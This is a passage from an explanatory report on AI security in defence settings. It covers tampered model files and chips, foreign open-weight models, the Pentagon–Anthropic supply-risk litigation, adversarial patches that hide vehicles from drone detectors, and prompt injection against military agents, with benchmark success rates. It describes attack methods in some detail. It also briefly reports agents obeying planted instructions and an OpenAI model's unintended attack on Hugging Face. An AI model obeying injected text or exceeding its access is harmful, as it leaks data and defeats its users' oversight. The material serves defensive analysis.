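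Engineers can avoid this by using a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and labels, or by opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. Scanners that look for dangerous commands are a weaker defence. In 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed because their files were deliberately broken. The harmful commands were placed first, so they ran before the computer reached the error. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are just numbers, which the format allows.

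Digital signatures let a buyer detect a substituted file. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone swaps the model on a download site, the check fails. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the developer may have signed a file that was already corrupted. Amazon itself shipped the sabotaged version of its Q coding assistant, so a signature from Amazon would have been genuine. The same limit applies to signed updates for drones and other devices.

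Attackers can also corrupt a system through the software libraries it uses. In December 2024 they compromised Ultralytics, a popular library for running YOLO detectors, by tampering with the automatic process that builds its releases. Users who installed the new version got a hidden cryptocurrency miner, though the published source code looked clean. A military team building a vehicle detector that week could have installed the corrupted version without making any obvious mistake.

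A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every library and version in a product. For an AI system, it should also include the base model and the datasets. When a bad release is reported, an organisation with good lists can find the affected systems in minutes instead of asking each supplier. The lists don't help anyone spot a bad release before it is reported, and their accuracy depends on the supplier's honesty and thoroughness.

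Chips are the hardest part to check. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny malicious circuit that slowly stored charge when a program ran an unusual sequence of instructions. Once enough charge had built up, the circuit gave that program complete control. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to run the right sequence, just as they are unlikely to include the input that triggers a backdoor in a model.

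That was a laboratory demonstration, but suspect parts do reach weapons. A US Senate inquiry in 2012 found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, mostly fraud rather than sabotage. Buying from vetted factories and inspecting samples lowers the risk, but inspection often destroys the chip, so it can't be used on every one.

### Foreign open-weight models

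An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Some of the best are Chinese. Toh notes that Congress moved in December 2025 to bar US intelligence agencies from using one of them, DeepSeek.

The risk of using a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's depends on how people use it. Someone who types into DeepSeek's own app sends the text to a Chinese company. If an agency runs the downloaded weights on an isolated computer, no data goes to China, but the agency still doesn't know what the developers trained the model to do.

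In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that when it asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write code, 19% of the answers had serious flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike did not think this was deliberate, and suggested that political training had caused it by accident. Even so, an irrelevant word made the code less safe, and a backdoor would look roughly the same from outside.

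A ban on Chinese models is hard to enforce because anyone can retrain one, rename it and build it into a product. A component list that names the base model would reveal this if the supplier filled it in truthfully. A ban would also exclude harmless foreign models while allowing an American one trained on poisoned web pages. Wherever a model comes from, it is useful to test it on its intended task and limit the actions its output can cause, though a test can miss a well-hidden trigger.

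### When the supplier is the suspected risk

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic concerns a supplier that openly refused some uses of its product, whereas the threats described so far involve someone secretly corrupting a product.

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered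 its removal within 180 days.

The government argues that commanders who build a model into their operations need to know that it will work for any lawful order, and that a supplier with its own red lines makes this uncertain. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It denied wanting the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

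Anthropic replies that the government is punishing it for disagreeing. It argues that the law is aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a system, and that the government has not shown any hostility or bad motive on Anthropic's part. The company also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the secretary will have "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor if the designation stands.

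The courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one of them. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's supporting record "slim".

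On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion and that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. At the earlier hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

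Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

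Each side has a point about security. A supplier could train hidden behaviour into a model, and the experiments above suggest that its customer might not find it. But this is true of every supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it isn't by itself a reason to single out Anthropic. However, a supplier's good motives don't guarantee that its model will stay available, and a unit that loses a tool in the middle of an operation is in the same trouble whether the cause is sabotage, a contract term or an order from its own headquarters.

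The practical defence is being able to change suppliers quickly. Toh reports that Congress told the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms that reduce dependence on one company's technology and make systems easier to connect, but did not require the agencies to use them. Even with such terms, engineers would have to test the replacement from the beginning, and they could not read its weights either.

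## How can an enemy fool a model that reads sensor data?

An enemy who cannot reach the training data, the supplier or the computer can still attempt an evasion attack by changing the scene in front of the sensor. An evasion patch exploits what the model learned from untampered data, so it does not need the false training labels that the patches in the Dutch poisoning trial relied on.

### Why small changes add up

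Take the simplest possible recogniser, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

Suppose it reports a tank whenever the score is above zero, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All the changes then pull in the same direction, and the score falls by

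ε × ( |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*| )

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the score shifts by 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, few people would notice a change of 0.05 in each. But the change lowers a picture's score from 0.4 to −0.1, so the recogniser no longer reports the tank.

Random noise of the same size does much less harm because most of it cancels out. Its typical effect here is 0.05 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.016. The gap is wider for larger pictures. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the attacker's shift is 100 times bigger, but the typical effect of noise is only ten times bigger.

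A deep network behaves almost linearly when the changes to its input are small. The gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the score rises as each input rises, then does the job that the weights do in a linear model. Training software already calculates gradients to adjust the network's weights, so an attacker can run the same software, hold the weights fixed and adjust the picture instead. The approximation only holds for small changes, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google set out this explanation in 2014. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

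Faint patterns are of little use on a battlefield because the enemy seldom controls the pixels. Object detectors also resist tiny changes better than models that assign one label to a whole picture, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). A patch instead makes a large change in a small area. In the linear example, changing 50 of the 1,000 inputs by 1.0 also shifts the score by 0.5.

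A printed patch has to work from many viewpoints, so the designer's software pastes it into thousands of pictures at random sizes, angles and brightness levels, and adjusts it to lower the average score across them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. They often add a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

### What the attacker needs to know

Calculating a model's gradients requires its weights. Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that an enemy who has copied a model can use the copy to design attacks. The enemy could get this copy from a captured drone.

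An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient by sending the model pictures, changing one input at a time, and reading the scores. That takes about 1,000 queries for the small example above. It would take over 1.2 million for a colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels, though cleverer methods need far fewer. The larger obstacle is that a military drone does not return scores to the enemy, though a commercial product built on the same model might.

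The remaining option is to design the pattern on a stand-in model and hope it also fools the target. It often does to some extent, because models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes patches designed to hide vehicles from drones with both ordinary and infrared cameras. In digital tests, where software pastes the patches into stored pictures, they hid 58% to 70% of vehicles from the detector they were designed for and 45% to 57% from other detectors.

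Other results vary more between detectors. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology designed an infrared pattern to hide people from the detector YOLOv5. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports digital success rates of 81% on YOLOv5, 86% on RetinaNet, 60% on Faster R-CNN and 24% on YOLOv8, a later detector in the same family as YOLOv5. An attacker who guesses the wrong model could therefore lose most of the effect, and would probably not find out until the pattern failed.

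### Tests from the air

Distance is a serious problem for the attacker. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a 2-metre decal on vehicle roofs. They designed it using seven virtual vehicles and tested it on three others. The target was a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. From almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded as follows:

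| Camera height | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Each pixel covers more ground as the camera climbs, so the decal's fine detail blurs. The decal's success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

The same decal barely affected four object detectors. Its best result was 1.8 percentage points above that of an ordinary decal of the same size. Any large object on a roof can confuse a detector, so without this comparison researchers may credit the pattern with an effect that a plain board would also have had.

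Printing also imposes limits. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. Restricting a decal to printable colours did not always weaken it, and made it more effective against three of the six models that mark vehicle pixels. But when the team also limited fine detail and required the decal to resemble an ordinary design, the success rate of a smaller decal fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

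Shrestha and colleagues then printed the 2-metre design at reduced scale, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the design never hid the vehicle from the detector. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, so the result is consistent with the 12% that the simulation predicted. They warn against applying the 13% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

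Attacks tested on real cars have had more success. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared how far patches on a car's roof and strips laid on the ground around it lowered a detector's confidence that an object was present. In edited pictures, the strips lowered it by 86% and the roof patches by 73%. Outdoors, the roof patches worked better. When filmed from about 40 metres up, they lowered confidence by 66% to 80%, compared with 25% to 57% for the strips. In a car park filmed from a drone at about 60 metres, the roof patches lowered it by 25% to 79%.

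Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil the effect, while a roof patch moves with the car. Their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 experiment by other researchers, so the results may not be new evidence. Lower confidence does not always mean the detector misses the car, because it discards a box only when the score falls below a set threshold.

Bad weather does not reliably help the defender. Simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes reduced the effect of the ground strips from 86% to 78%, but they also reduced the detector's accuracy on cars with no patch from 56 to 34 out of 100.

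### Infrared and radar

A thermal camera measures heat radiation, so a coloured print may not affect it. But materials differ in how strongly they radiate, so aluminium foil looks cold even when it is as warm as the cloth beside it. Chen and colleagues made patches from foil and insulating tape and filmed people wearing them, mostly from 2 to 8 metres away. They also built a panel of 24 small tiles whose heat radiation changes with voltage, so the wearer can switch patterns. The table shows how often each version hid the person.

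| Patch | Indoors | Fields | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Foil, field pattern | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| Foil, city pattern | 94% | 69% | 80% |
| Switchable panel, field pattern | not reported | 82% | 42% |
| Switchable panel, city pattern | not reported | 69% | 56% |

A soldier wearing a foil pattern made for fields would lose most of its benefit on walking into a town. The switchable panel is meant to solve this, but in both settings it did worse than foil with the matching pattern. The paper's abstract reports that switching raises success to as much as 91.55%, but that figure does not appear in the paper's tables.

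In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), cold patches worn by pedestrians succeeded every time from 4.8 to 6 metres and more than 85% of the time at 8.4 metres. These distances suit a camera at a gate. A drone diving at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last 8 metres in about half a second, so such tests are little evidence of whether the patches would hide someone from a reconnaissance drone.

Long and colleagues' patch works at longer range and against both visible-light and infrared cameras. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a multicoloured board warms unevenly and shows a second pattern in infrared. The team trained a small network to predict the infrared pattern from the colours, then designed both patterns together. In their comparison, the patch hid vehicles 72% of the time in visible light and 76% in infrared, compared with 3% to 11% for single-colour boards. They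 report that a 1.2-metre board on a car roof worked outdoors from roughly 10 to 100 metres, but they do not give success rates for those tests. The infrared effect depends on sunshine, so it should weaken at night.

The evidence on radar is less mature. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed picture, and works through cloud and darkness. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated metal corner reflectors with 30-centimetre edges on and around military vehicles. Four reflectors in calculated positions fooled a recognition model 69% of the time, compared with 7% for four in random positions. Eight reflectors raised the success rate to 82%. The enemy did not need to know the direction from which the radar would look.

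Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a real SAR system. If it works, it could be harder to catch than a painted pattern because people find radar images hard to read and so rely more on the model.

### Camouflage, decoys and signal interference

Armies had many ways to mislead observers before AI models existed. Ordinary camouflage blends an object into its surroundings and works on both people and software. An evasion pattern instead targets features that a model relies on, and may look garish to a person.

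*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, describes patterns designed to fool a detector using only standard camouflage colours. The software changes only the borders between the patches. A detector scored 0.70 out of 1 on computer-generated people whose clothes had random patches in a set of night colours, and 0.26 when the patches had the optimised arrangement. Changing to a different set of colours removed most of the effect, which suggests that fading or mud might do the same. The team did not test printed cloth.

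Decoys are built to attract fire. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had used wooden copies of its HIMARS rocket launchers to draw at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A good decoy fools both a drone's operator and its recognition model, and it usually keeps working after a software update.

Jamming attacks the radio link instead of the picture. In 2023, analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and identified Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. In a 2012 demonstration, a University of Texas team used false navigation signals to take control of a small helicopter drone.

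Armies adopt on-board recognition partly to counter jamming, and the more they use it, the more an enemy gains by misleading the camera. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed the radar attack in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* to match what an electronic jammer could do to the signal. If the attack works outside the laboratory, a jammer could mislead a recognition model without blinding the radar.

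In the closest known field case, which involved no optimisation, satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Russia has not explained the tyres, and they may have had another purpose, such as protecting the wings from drones.

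### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most established defence. Engineers attack the model during training and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. In a 2018 test by Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 3% cut an ordinary model's accuracy on small photographs from 95% to under 4%. The adversarially trained model kept 46% accuracy under the same attack, but scored only 87% on clean pictures. Training took roughly eight times as much computation because the software ran a seven-step attack at every update. The protection mainly covers the kind of change used in training, so a model hardened against faint noise may still fail against a patch.

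Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter a model's answer. One method, published by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has a clear majority, it is possible to calculate how large a change would be needed to overturn it. On a large set of everyday photographs, the method guaranteed correct answers for 49% of pictures, as long as the total change stayed below 0.5, which is equivalent to changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range. The guarantee therefore does not cover a patch.

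PatchCleanser, a 2022 method from Princeton University, defends against patches by masking different parts of a picture in turn and comparing the model's answers. It guaranteed correct labels for 62% of photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and it labelled 84% of clean photographs correctly. However, the model has to run dozens of times for each picture, and the result applies to labelling whole photographs, which is easier than finding several vehicles in one frame. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that robust training and certification often make models larger or slower. This is a problem for a drone with a small computer and battery.

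Using several sensors forces the attacker to fool them all at once. When Long and colleagues left out the network that predicts infrared patterns, their patch's success in infrared fell from 74% to 21%. This suggests that a second camera would stop many patches designed for only one kind of light, though it would also add weight, use more power and cost more. But the complete patch fooled both cameras, so a second camera makes the attack harder without preventing it.

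A defence that needs fewer resources is to look again from a different position. If a pattern hides a truck in 70% of views and the views are independent, the truck stays hidden in all five views only 17% of the time. Real views are not fully independent, since neighbouring video frames look almost the same. The roof decal works much less well at slanted angles, which suggests that moving the drone helps more than taking extra frames from one place.

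Human checkers are good at catching false alarms but much worse at catching vehicles that the model missed. They can see that a box labelled "missile launcher" contains a bus, but a missed vehicle has no box to check. To find it, they would have to look through the pictures that the model marked as empty. At ten seconds each, 10,000 pictures would take one analyst almost 28 hours. An army that uses a model to save analysts' time cannot have them recheck everything, but they could review a random sample and every picture of the most important sites.

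### GARD and its successor

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). At the time, researchers were publishing defences that others soon broke. In 2018 a team from MIT and Berkeley had examined nine recent defences and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. GARD funded companies and universities to develop the theory of robust models, build defences that would work against many kinds of attack, and test them under realistic conditions.

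GARD's most lasting products were tools. Armory is a test platform that runs the same attacks against different defences, so that engineers can compare the results fairly. APRICOT is a set of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library started by IBM. In 2024 DARPA started handing the tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

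The programme did not produce the general guarantee in its name, and the limits of the certified methods above show that such a guarantee is still far off. DARPA's next programme in this area, SABER, concentrates on red teams that attack AI-enabled battlefield systems.

### Are engineered patterns worth the trouble?

Sceptics say an enemy doesn't need this mathematics when simple tricks work. Their favourite example is a DARPA exercise that Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Eight US Marines tried to reach a robot whose detector had been trained to recognise people walking, and all eight got there undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

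An attacker who uses wooden launchers and cardboard boxes also does not need to guess which model the other side uses. Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies that likewise found printed patches much less effective against overhead detectors than digital tests had suggested.

A pattern engineered to fool a model can defeat a whole fleet of drones. Every drone of one type may run the same weights, so a pattern that fools one should fool the rest until their owner changes the model. Designing the pattern is expensive, but each copy costs only a sheet of printed vinyl. An army could put the printed pattern on every truck, whereas a decoy protects only one position.

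That argument holds for the drones but is weaker for the trucks. Shrestha and colleagues made a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, and each one fooled the model in the picture it was made for. A single printable decal for all vehicles fooled the model in only 42% of the same pictures. The infrared patches also lost much of their effect against the wrong background. One pattern might therefore fool every drone in a fleet, but only when the vehicle, height and scenery suit it.

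The sceptics currently have the better case on hiding vehicles from a reconnaissance drone at 50 metres or more. Their case is weaker for radar, where a person may be unable to spot the trick, and for a drone that chooses its own target with nobody watching. It is weakest once the enemy has captured a drone and can test patterns on its model.

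## How can language models and agents on military networks be misled?

Text can mislead a language model much as a painted pattern misleads a drone's camera. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker only has to get a sentence into an email, a web page or a supplier's document, all of which military staff give their models to read. This doesn't require a password or a copy of the model's weights.

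### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an officer asks a chat tool to summarise an email, the software joins three texts:

*x* = developer's rules + officer's request + email

The model then calculates a likely next token from the whole of *x*. The software puts markers between the parts, but these are tokens too, and the same weights process everything. The email has to influence the output for the model to summarise it, and nothing in the calculation stops it from doing so in the same way as the officer's request.

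Developers train models on examples in which the right response ignores commands inside an email. Models trained this way usually ignore such commands, but may still follow some.

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program would paste it into its own command and run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate channel for data. In ordinary work, the same sentence can also be either data or an instruction, depending on the task. "Please reply by Friday" is information if an officer wants a summary of the email, but an instruction if the officer has told an agent to deal with the inbox.

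OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. One practical reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that the attack arrives in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

### One email, step by step

Suppose an agent at a supply depot summarises the day's emails from suppliers and sends each supplier a receipt. One email, about a delivery of tents, contains an instruction to attach the depot's price list to the reply. If nothing stops this, the supplier learns what its competitors charge.

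| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The email arrives. | A mail filter holds messages from unknown senders. |
| The software passes the email to the model. | A second filter looks for text that resembles instructions to a model. |
| The model processes the sentence. | Training has taught the model to ignore commands in emails. |
| The agent tries to open the price list. | The agent's account has no permission to open it. |
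| The agent tries to send the reply. | A fixed rule blocks attachments to outside addresses, or an officer has to approve them. |
| The reply leaves the network. | A scanner stops files marked as internal, and a log helps staff investigate. |

The text filter and the training both depend on recognising a suspicious sentence, so an attacker can keep rewording it until it gets through. Ordinary software enforces the permission and the attachment rule, so they work regardless of the wording.

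In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email could make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

An attacker may want to corrupt the agent's work rather than steal a file. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes 3,000 trials in which researchers planted instructions in industrial documents. The attacks succeeded 65.1% of the time overall and 62.8% in procurement tasks. Instructions to falsify the output worked best, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance, which forecasts when a machine will need repair. An air force that relied on such forecasts might ground a sound aircraft or fly a faulty one. Permissions and attachment rules would not help, because the agent opens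 only the documents it is supposed to and sends nothing outside.

### What agents add

A plain chat tool misled by an attacker gives a bad answer, which a person may notice before acting on it, but an agent can carry out the attacker's planted instruction itself.

Agents often work through their user's account, so they can open whatever the user can open. An officer with access to 40 shared folders may need only one for a given task, but the agent can reach all 40. The supplier in the example has no access to these folders but uses the officer's access through the agent. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The access log may record the theft under the officer's name, making it look like ordinary work.

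Reco, which sells security software, misled an AI agent for sales staff by planting a fake internal note in one customer's record. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Fable model, followed the note and looked up a different company's deals, even though the developer had explicitly instructed the model to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them. This is a single case from a company with a commercial interest in the result, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work.

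An agent's tools determine how much damage it can do when misled. An agent that can only search a document library can expose documents to its user. If it can also send email, it can expose them to the enemy, and if it can run programs, it might delete them.

Many agents also save notes for later sessions. If a planted instruction gets into these notes, it can affect the agent's work long after someone has deleted the original email. Ana Maria Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

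Agents can also mislead each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task came across a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, followed them in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI built the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it happens in normal use. On a military network, an agent with access to outside email could pass an attacker's instruction to an agent without that access.

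### How harmless facts add up to a secret

Broad access creates a further risk even if every document the agent opens is harmless. Suppose an enemy thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain brigade will deploy next month. The enemy then learns that the brigade has cancelled leave, brought forward its dental checks and booked railway wagons. Assume that each fact is five times as likely if the brigade is about to deploy, and that the facts are otherwise independent. The odds are then

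(1/99) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 1.26

which is a probability of about 56%. Any one of the facts alone would have raised it only to about 5%.

US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Afghanistan and Syria. The map traced the perimeters by combining thousands of runs by soldiers, each of which revealed little on its own.

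Before agents, the effort of finding and reading the files gave some protection. A clerk might have had permission to see the leave, dental and railway records but would rarely have read all three. An agent can search them in seconds and may combine them when answering an innocent question about the brigade's schedule. File permissions do not prevent this, because the software checks each file separately.

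An armed force could give each agent access to the records of one project only, or have a person review any summary that draws on several collections. Both measures make the agents less useful, since people use them largely to bring scattered information together.

### How often attacks succeed

Much of the best public evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

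In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read, left it out of its summary and presented the rest as normal. The agent's log would record what had happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

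Gray Swan turned the best attacks, about 1,800 of them, into a benchmark. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The figures come from OpenAI's system card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, both published in September 2026.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
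| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | not reported | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not reported | not reported | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | not reported | 27.0% |

Anthropic puts most other companies' leading models between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The comparison is inexact because the two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and had different safeguards switched on. The models tested were also commercial versions, and those on GenAI.mil may have other filters and tools. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November.

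Even a success rate of 0.1% matters when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. If an email reaches 1,000 agents that each have a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, on average one will follow them. But Dziemian and colleagues let their attackers see the agent's conversation in advance and told them exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess, so the rates in the competition are probably higher than an outsider would achieve.

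Fixed collections of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. In July, The Decoder reported a 15-attempt attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%, probably because Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Attackers who adapt succeed much more often. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 57% of its attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

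How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the task. In February 2026, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a desktop computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. In Anthropic's desktop tests of Fable 5.1 in September, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. The leading models have become better at resisting attacks during desktop tasks, but an adaptive attacker can still succeed against them in coding tasks.

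Smaller, cheaper models tend to be more vulnerable to attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes several of them, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and 41.9% succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Only 8.4% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75% to 53% under attack. An enemy who cannot take over an agent may therefore still make it much less useful.

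### The Army's cyber agents

The US Army is using agents to defend its own networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about a dozen people. The task force began with agents for a handful of roles, such as data engineer, and has since planned a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. These teams are normally made up of human specialists. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force trains the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test network, while people check and retrain them, and then lets them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network.

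Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says none of its agents "have strayed to this point". He says the command treats each agent like a human operator with basic permissions and gradually loosens the restrictions as the agent learns.

This is a sensible way to deal with honest mistakes but less suited to prompt injection. Human analysts would not obey an instruction they found in a log file, so restrictions based on human experience may not account for an agent that does. Good work in training is also weak evidence that an agent will resist an attack, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its robustness.

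For Project Griffin, its separate plan for agents that act against intruders, the Army received over 100 proposals and had narrowed them to two companies by mid-October. The planned system, called IRON, will work through existing security products such as Microsoft Defender. The Army's request to industry, described in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents*, requires several controls:

- Administrators can set how confident the system must be before it takes a given kind of action.
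- The system keeps a complete record of every action.
- A "master kill switch" can stop pending actions within seconds.
- An undo function reverses the commands that agents have sent to security products.

Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, worried that an enemy could attack the agents themselves. He called an OpenAI model's recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face a reality check. Nobody had intended that attack, and Sok asked his audience to consider what an enemy could do on purpose.

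His worry is well founded, because cyber defence agents have to read text that intruders write. An intruder chooses the file names and web requests that end up in a network's logs, and could put an instruction in them. A misled agent might ignore the break-in, or wrongly identify healthy computers as infected and cut them off. The undo function could reconnect the computers, but it could not recover the hours in which an intruder went unnoticed or any files they had copied. The confidence setting may not help either, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

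Leaving agents out of network defence is also risky, because attackers already use them and a human analyst who needs an hour to read an alert cannot keep up with a break-in that takes minutes. The safest early use is probably to let agents isolate single machines, which is quick to reverse, while people keep control of passwords and network-wide settings.

### Defences, guarantees and costs

Training a model to resist attacks causes its users little inconvenience and has brought large gains. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The company then used such attacks in training. In its own tests, the share of attacks that models resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports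 that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

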